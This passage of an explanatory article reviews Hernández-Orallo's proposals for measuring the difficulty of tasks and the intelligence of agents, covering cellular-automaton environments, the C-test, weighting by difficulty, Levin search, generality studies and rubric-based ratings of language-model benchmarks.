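At a tolerance of 0.25, the order of difficulty changed with the larger sample. Rule 110's difficulty rose from 3.10 to 8.87, or from about 9 draws to about 470, and it went from the easiest of the four rules to the third easiest. One cause is that the larger sample contained a better policy. The highest score under rule 110 rose from 0.74 to 0.81 and the average from 0.57 to 0.58, which moved the threshold for success from about 0.70 to 0.75, higher than any score in the smaller sample. Finding a single better policy by chance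 can thus turn hundreds of successes into failures, even though a tolerance is meant to make the measure depend less on the best policy.

The claim of robustness fails for rule 110 even at the tolerances that Hernández-Orallo singles out. The rule's difficulty rose from 8.07 in the smaller sample to 10.15 in the larger one at a tolerance of 0.05, and from 7.74 to 10.01 at 0.10. Each increase means more than four times as many draws. Rule 110 was the third easiest environment at 0.05 and the second easiest at 0.10 in the smaller sample, but the hardest at both tolerances in the larger one. The claim holds for rule 184, whose difficulty changed by little more than 0.1 at these tolerances, and for rule 122, whose difficulty changed by less than 0.6.

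Measuring tolerance from a perfect score of 1, as Hernández-Orallo does in his follow-up note, would remove this source of instability. But no policy under rule 164 scored above 0.54 in the reported runs, so with a tolerance of 0.25 no known policy would succeed there, and its difficulty could not be estimated.

The comparison with ħ is less one-sided than the conclusion suggests. For rule 110, ħ rose by 8 while D(0) rose by 3.5, and in fresh runs ħ had been only 3. But ħ did not change for rules 122 and 164, whereas D(0) rose for both. The ranking by ħ did not reverse either, although it contained ties.

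The shapes of the curves, on which discriminating power depends, are also uncertain. Hernández-Orallo describes the positive half as concave for rule 110, with most of the improvement coming early, and as convex for the other three. In the smaller sample, rule 110's curve completed three quarters of its rise in the first 35% of the distance to D(0), while rule 184's took 73%. In the larger sample, the figures were 71% for rule 110 and 68% for rule 184. He reports that the curves kept their shape, but by this measure the contrast between the two rules disappeared.

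### Complex patterns and difficult tasks

Elementary cellular automata are well known for the patterns they produce when their successive rows are stacked into a picture. Earlier studies by Hector Zenil and others ranked the automata by the complexity of these pictures, using two methods. Both methods ranked the four rules here in the same order, from simplest to most complex: 164, 184, 122, 110.

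Difficulty did not follow that order. With 1,900 policies and zero tolerance, rule 184 was the easiest and rule 164, which has the simplest pattern, was third. At a tolerance of 0.25, the extremes of that order were reversed, with rule 110 the easiest and rule 164 the hardest, but rule 110 was no longer the easiest in the larger sample.

Four rules are too few to establish whether pattern complexity and difficulty are correlated across all 256 rules. Even a perfect match between the two rankings would occur by chance one time in 24. But rule 164 is enough to refute the idea that one determines the other, because it has the simplest pattern and is not the easiest environment in either sample.

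Reversing the rewards shows, without any ranking, that difficulty can change with the goal even when the automaton stays the same. The policies cannot observe rewards, so the agents would make the same moves and the ring would go through the same states. But rule 164's difficulty at zero tolerance would fall from 8.81 to 1.11, or from about 450 draws to 2, because policies that leave the ring without 1s are very common.

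Hernández-Orallo also estimated the complexity of each agent's actions by compressing its list of 300 moves and writes, then compared the result with the agent's score. Agents with complex lists did not tend to have higher scores, and their scores varied less than those of agents with simple lists, partly because fewer policies produced complex lists. The complexity of the policies was also almost unrelated to their scores, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.16 in chained runs. However, more complex policies were more varied, so the best of them sometimes scored higher than any simple policy.

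### Predators and prey

In all of these environments, a single agent interacts with the automaton. The journal version adds a setting with several agents, which can become predators or prey and may need to coordinate. Under the definitions, each role has its own difficulty, so the same chase can be easy for the prey and hard for the predator.

Difficulty in such a setting also depends on the other agents. A predator needs only a simple policy to catch prey that stands still, but may need a partner to corner prey that flees. Running straight at the prey may be enough if the partner always blocks the escape route, but if the partner wanders at random, the predator may need a much more complex policy, or no policy may succeed reliably. A difficulty calculated with one partner therefore does not carry over to another, even under the same rules.

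## From single environments to a measure of intelligence

A response curve describes a single environment, but an intelligence test combines results from many. Its designer therefore has to decide which environments to include and how much weight to give each. From 2014 on, Hernández-Orallo tried to base both decisions on difficulty.

### A test for dolphins and programs

Universal psychometrics is the programme of measuring cognitive abilities in humans, other animals, machines and groups of them with common methods. In his follow-up note, Hernández-Orallo illustrates it with a task that researchers have given to a dolphin, a sea lion, pigeons, salamanders and elephants. In the dolphin's version, the animal earns a reward for choosing whichever of two panels has fewer dots. Results from one species would measure the task's difficulty for that species only, so a common scale needs a measure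 of difficulty derived from the task itself.

Hernández-Orallo simulated the task with 1 to 16 dots per panel. The dots vary in size, so the darker panel does not always have more of them. One of his programs samples 100 random points on each panel, without counting dots, and chooses the panel where fewer points land on a dot. It is right 87% of the time with 100 points, 85% with 50, 75% with 10, and 57.5% with one. Many animal studies treat 80% as success, so 50 points are enough to pass. At that threshold, the task's difficulty is at most that of this short program, regardless of how animals score. An experimenter who wants to know whether an animal can count needs a higher threshold, or panels where darkness is a less reliable guide to the number of dots.

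### Letter series

Hernández-Orallo had already built a test around calculated difficulties, the C-test, published around 2000. Test-takers give the next letter in a series. The series a, d, g, j continues with m and has difficulty 9. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g, because it alternates between a sequence that moves forward two letters at a time and one that moves back one. Its difficulty is 12. Difficulty is measured by Levin's Kt, which counts running time as well as program length.

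The test has the same number of series at each difficulty. The score adds up the share of correct answers at each level, either with equal weights or with more weight for harder levels. In preliminary experiments, people's success was related to the calculated difficulty, and their results correlated with their IQ test scores.

The calculation takes a lot of computing. Legg and Veness pointed out that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running over 2 trillion programs. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, replies that test designers can do this work in advance, and that doing so is better than giving every test-taker thousands of useless tasks. This is a good argument for a fixed set of items, but it doesn't help if the calculation is too long to finish.

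In *C-tests revisited* (2015), Hernández-Orallo disputes some researchers' view that Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence extends the C-test to interactive tasks. In a letter series, the program that generates the series is also the solution a test-taker needs to continue it, so the task and the solution have the same complexity. In an interactive task the two complexities can differ, as in the earlier example of repeating a random string. Legg and Hutter's formula uses the complexity of the task, but Hernández-Orallo argues that the complexity of the solution made a series hard.

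### Why simple environments should not dominate

Legg and Hutter's weights, which give a few simple environments almost all the influence, also make the choice of reference machine more important. If two machines assign complexities that differ by up to 10 bits, the complexity of a 1,000-bit environment changes by at most 1%, but its weight, 2^(−K), can change by a factor of 1,024. The weights of the simple environments that dominate the score can change by the same factor. A universal distribution can approximate any computable distribution, so with a suitable machine the formula can become virtually any performance measure.

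Even the way programs mark their end affects the result. If programs consist of 4-bit characters, one of which is reserved as an end marker, all programs of a given length together have 15/16 of the weight of those one character shorter. With 12-bit characters the fraction is 4,095/4,096, so the weights are nearly constant over a short range of lengths. If there is only one program of each length, every extra bit halves the weight. The total must be finite, so the weights must eventually decline, and very complex environments have almost no influence. Hernández-Orallo objects that a test should give hard tasks at least as much weight as easy ones.

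### Choosing the difficulty first

His alternative is to decide how much each difficulty counts before choosing any tasks. Let d(μ) be difficulty as in the follow-up note, the length of the shortest policy that succeeds in task μ by coming within a tolerance ε of a perfect score. The score of an agent π is then

Ψ(π) = Σ w(h) · Ψ_h(π), summed over all difficulties h

Ψ_h(π) = Σ p(μ|h) · A(π, μ), summed over all tasks with d(μ) = h

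Here w(h) is the weight of difficulty h, and p(μ|h) is the probability of choosing task μ given difficulty h. A(π, μ) is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. Plotting Ψ_h(π) against h gives the agent response curve, which shows one agent's results at each level of difficulty. Two agents with the same total can have different curves, since one may be better at easy tasks and the other at hard ones.

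The C-test could give every series of the same difficulty an equal chance, but infinitely many interactive tasks may share a difficulty, so they cannot all be equally likely. One option is to weight the tasks at each difficulty by 2^(−K(μ)), which favours simple tasks. Another is to choose a policy first. The designer fixes a difficulty h and picks a policy of length h, all of which can be equally likely because there are finitely many. The designer then picks a task that this policy solves, again favouring simple tasks. Hernández-Orallo considered choosing a policy first worthwhile only for designers who generate tasks and policies together and check which policy solves which task. He later used the same idea of giving equal weight to solutions of the same difficulty to define what he calls policy-general intelligence.

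The formula for the three-step version doesn't require the chosen policy to be the shortest one that solves the task. Every policy solves an environment that gives full reward for any behaviour, so such an environment could appear at every level of difficulty. It would also have a high weight, since its program is short. To prevent this, the designer has to discard tasks that a shorter policy can solve.

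With that correction, no agent can score above zero on tasks whose difficulty exceeds its own length L(π):

If π succeeds in μ, then π is one of the policies that d(μ) compares, so d(μ) ≤ L(π).

Therefore, if d(μ) > L(π), the agent fails and A(π, μ) = 0.

The response curve of an 80-bit agent is therefore zero beyond difficulty 80. Its total stays finite even if every difficulty has a weight of 1, so the weights do not need to shrink as tasks get harder.

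The proof assumes that results below the threshold earn no credit and that running time does not matter. It also requires the exact value of d(μ). If a search misses the shortest solution, the estimated difficulty is too high and a short agent may appear to beat the limit. L(π) must include everything the agent knows at the start, but not what it learns during the task. If a short learning program masters chess within the time allowed, chess at that standard is easy by this definition.

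The limit is of little use for large systems. Hernández-Orallo suggests that a test could stop at difficulty 200, because searching through policies of 200 bits without prior knowledge is already very hard. A language model with billions of parameters is far longer than 200 bits, so the proof does not limit its score at any difficulty in the test.

The choice of reference machine also matters, and Hernández-Orallo concedes that it affects which tasks are likely at each difficulty. He replies that environments where every agent succeeds have very low difficulty and those where none can succeed have infinite difficulty, so a test restricted to the middle of the scale excludes both. But d(μ) also depends on the language in which policies are written. If policy lengths in two languages differ by at most 10 bits, switching between them can move a task by at most 10 levels. The machine therefore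 affects the balance between easy and hard tasks much less than in Legg and Hutter's formula, but it can still change the weights within each level by a factor of about a thousand.

### The cost of thinking and checking

Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Stochastic Tasks*, adds computing time to policy length. Difficulty becomes the logarithm of the total work needed to find a good policy and confirm that it is good:

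difficulty(μ) = min [ L(π) + log2 S(π, μ) + log2 B(π, μ) ], over all acceptable policies π

S is the expected number of computing steps per trial, excluding waiting time, and B is the number of trials needed to verify the policy. The formula comes from Levin's search. In phase i, this search runs every policy of length L up to i for 2^(i − L) steps, so a policy one bit shorter runs for twice as many steps. Reaching a 10-bit policy that needs 1,000 steps takes about 2^10 × 1,000 steps, or about a million, which corresponds to a difficulty of about 20 before counting verification.

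Verification matters because a bad policy can be lucky when chance affects the results. The number of trials is approximately

B = z² · Var(R) / (R_avg + ε − r*)²

R_avg is the policy's average result, r* is the best achievable average, and z depends on the required confidence (1.96 for 95%). Suppose each trial is a success or a failure, r* is 1 and ε is 0.1. A policy that succeeds 99% of the time needs about 5 trials, while one that succeeds 95% of the time needs about 73 because it is closer to the 90% threshold. The extra trials add about 4 bits to its cost. The search begins with two invented results, a 0 and a 1, so that a short run of identical results is not treated as certainty. It also requires r* in advance, which is a lot to require in an unfamiliar task.

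This revision fixes the earlier problem with chess, because simulating all 2^300 action sequences of a 300-step run now adds at least 300 bits. But it invalidates the proof that an agent scores zero beyond its own length, since a very short program may solve a very difficult task by running for an extremely long time. Hernández-Orallo proposes either limiting the number of steps or bringing back weights that decline with difficulty.

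An adaptive test also needs to rate the difficulty of individual questions. Dividing 1252 by 626 looks harder than dividing 6 by 3, but dividing 13528 by 13528 is easy for anyone who notices that the numbers are equal. Hernández-Orallo proposes finding the least demanding policy for division as a whole at every tolerance, from the loosest to the strictest. A question's difficulty is the resources required by the least demanding of these policies that answers it acceptably. This excludes a program that has memorised the answer to one question, but it does not exclude lucky guesses. In the dot task, a program that always chooses left may be the least demanding policy at a loose tolerance, and every pair with fewer dots on the left would then count as trivial.

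### Are better agents more general?

With a scale of difficulty, researchers can ask whether agents that are good at some tasks are also good at others. In people, results on different cognitive tests usually correlate. The psychologist Charles Spearman found that these correlations were weaker among more able people, averaging 0.47 in a group of normal ability and 0.78 in a group of low ability. Later researchers named this Spearman's law of diminishing returns, and there is still dispute over whether it is real or a statistical artefact.

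In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, Hernández-Orallo (2019) looked for the same pattern in artificial agents. He first used 23 programs from a 2015 video-game competition, with 49 games at five levels each. The average correlation between tasks was only 0.106, and it did not clearly rise or fall with the programs' ability.

Easy tasks cannot separate strong programs, so he then matched stronger programs with harder tasks. The games' official levels were useless for this because they had almost no correlation with average performance (−0.03). When he measured difficulty by each task's failure rate instead, the correlation between tasks rose with ability in some groupings, the reverse of Spearman's law, but the trend was significant in only two of the six groupings.

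Hernández-Orallo had submitted an early version of the other experiment to a conference in 2016. The experiment reused the cellular automata from the 2015 paper on environment difficulty. It ran 400 random policies under all 256 rules and found an average correlation of 0.125. Much of this could be due to policies that write 1s, which do well under many rules. Hernández-Orallo therefore reversed the rewards in half of the tasks. He also let policies observe whether the last reward was above 0.25, so that they would not all have the same average score. The correlation fell to 0.004.

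He then estimated each task's difficulty as the length of the shortest policy that scored in the top 10% of 400 random policies. When tasks were matched to ability using this estimate, the correlation rose very slightly among better agents. But a top-10% threshold depends on the sample, so this measure of difficulty was still partly relative to a population. Hernández-Orallo suggests a "universal law of augmenting returns" only as a hypothesis for further experiments. Random programs of at most 20 instructions are a poor test of it, since hardly any of them have high ability.

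### Back to existing systems

In the same paper, Hernández-Orallo recommends basing difficulty on policies instead of average performance. For video games, however, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo judged that this would take too much computation, so they returned to IRT and estimated difficulties from the results of existing programs. They collected the scores of about 40 learning programs on 49 Atari games and counted a score at or above human level as a success.

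IRT could not place eight of the games on the scale, seven because every program failed and one because every program succeeded. Yet a game that every program fails may be the most interesting one for measuring progress. Of the remaining 41 games, four had negative discrimination, meaning weaker programs were more likely to succeed than stronger ones.

One of these four, *Tennis*, had the highest estimated difficulty, 8.22, and a discrimination of −0.13. In the logistic model, these values give a program of ability 0 a 74% chance of success, so the game rated most difficult was fairly easy for such a program. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo suggest that a program could avoid heavy losses by never serving. The difficulty parameter loses its usual meaning when the curve slopes downwards, and a ranking by difficulty alone would not show this.

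They also proposed a measure of generality, based on how much an agent's results vary among tasks of the same difficulty. An agent that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it has no such variation, so its generality is infinite. This is true whether it stops at difficulty 2 or 5, so generality has to be reported together with ability. Adding new programs to the comparison can change all these figures.

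### Rating questions with a language model

A recent method removes this dependence on other test-takers without searching for policies. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* paper that Hernández-Orallo co-wrote, presents 18 rubrics that describe in advance each level of demands such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of natural science. A language model, GPT-4o, then uses the rubrics to rate each question. In *Scales++* (2025), which uses the same method to select smaller sets of test questions, the ratings run from 0 to 5.

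The resulting collection, ADeLe, contains 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues used it to study 15 language models. They had people check the ratings, partly through the Delphi method, a structured way for experts to reach agreement.

Comparing a model's answers with the ratings gives the model an ability score for each demand. According to *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a score of 3 in logical reasoning roughly means that the model should correctly answer half of the questions at level 3, provided that they demand no more than level 3 of anything else. This score does not change when another model is added to the comparison.

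This takes much less computation than a search through programs, and the profile can show why a model fails, for example whether it lacks knowledge or reasons badly. Policy complexity is a single number in bits and doesn't indicate which ability is missing. But rubric ratings reflect what a question appears to require, while a search for policies can uncover an unexpected shortcut. Someone rating the dot task might reasonably conclude that it requires counting, although sampling 50 random points in each panel is enough to pass. The rubrics partly account for such shortcuts because they also cover how hard a question is to guess and how unusual it is.

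The ratings also depend on the people who wrote the rubrics and the model that applies them, much as policy complexity depends on the choice of programming language. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that every classification of abilities reflects a particular culture, partly because people must be able to understand it.
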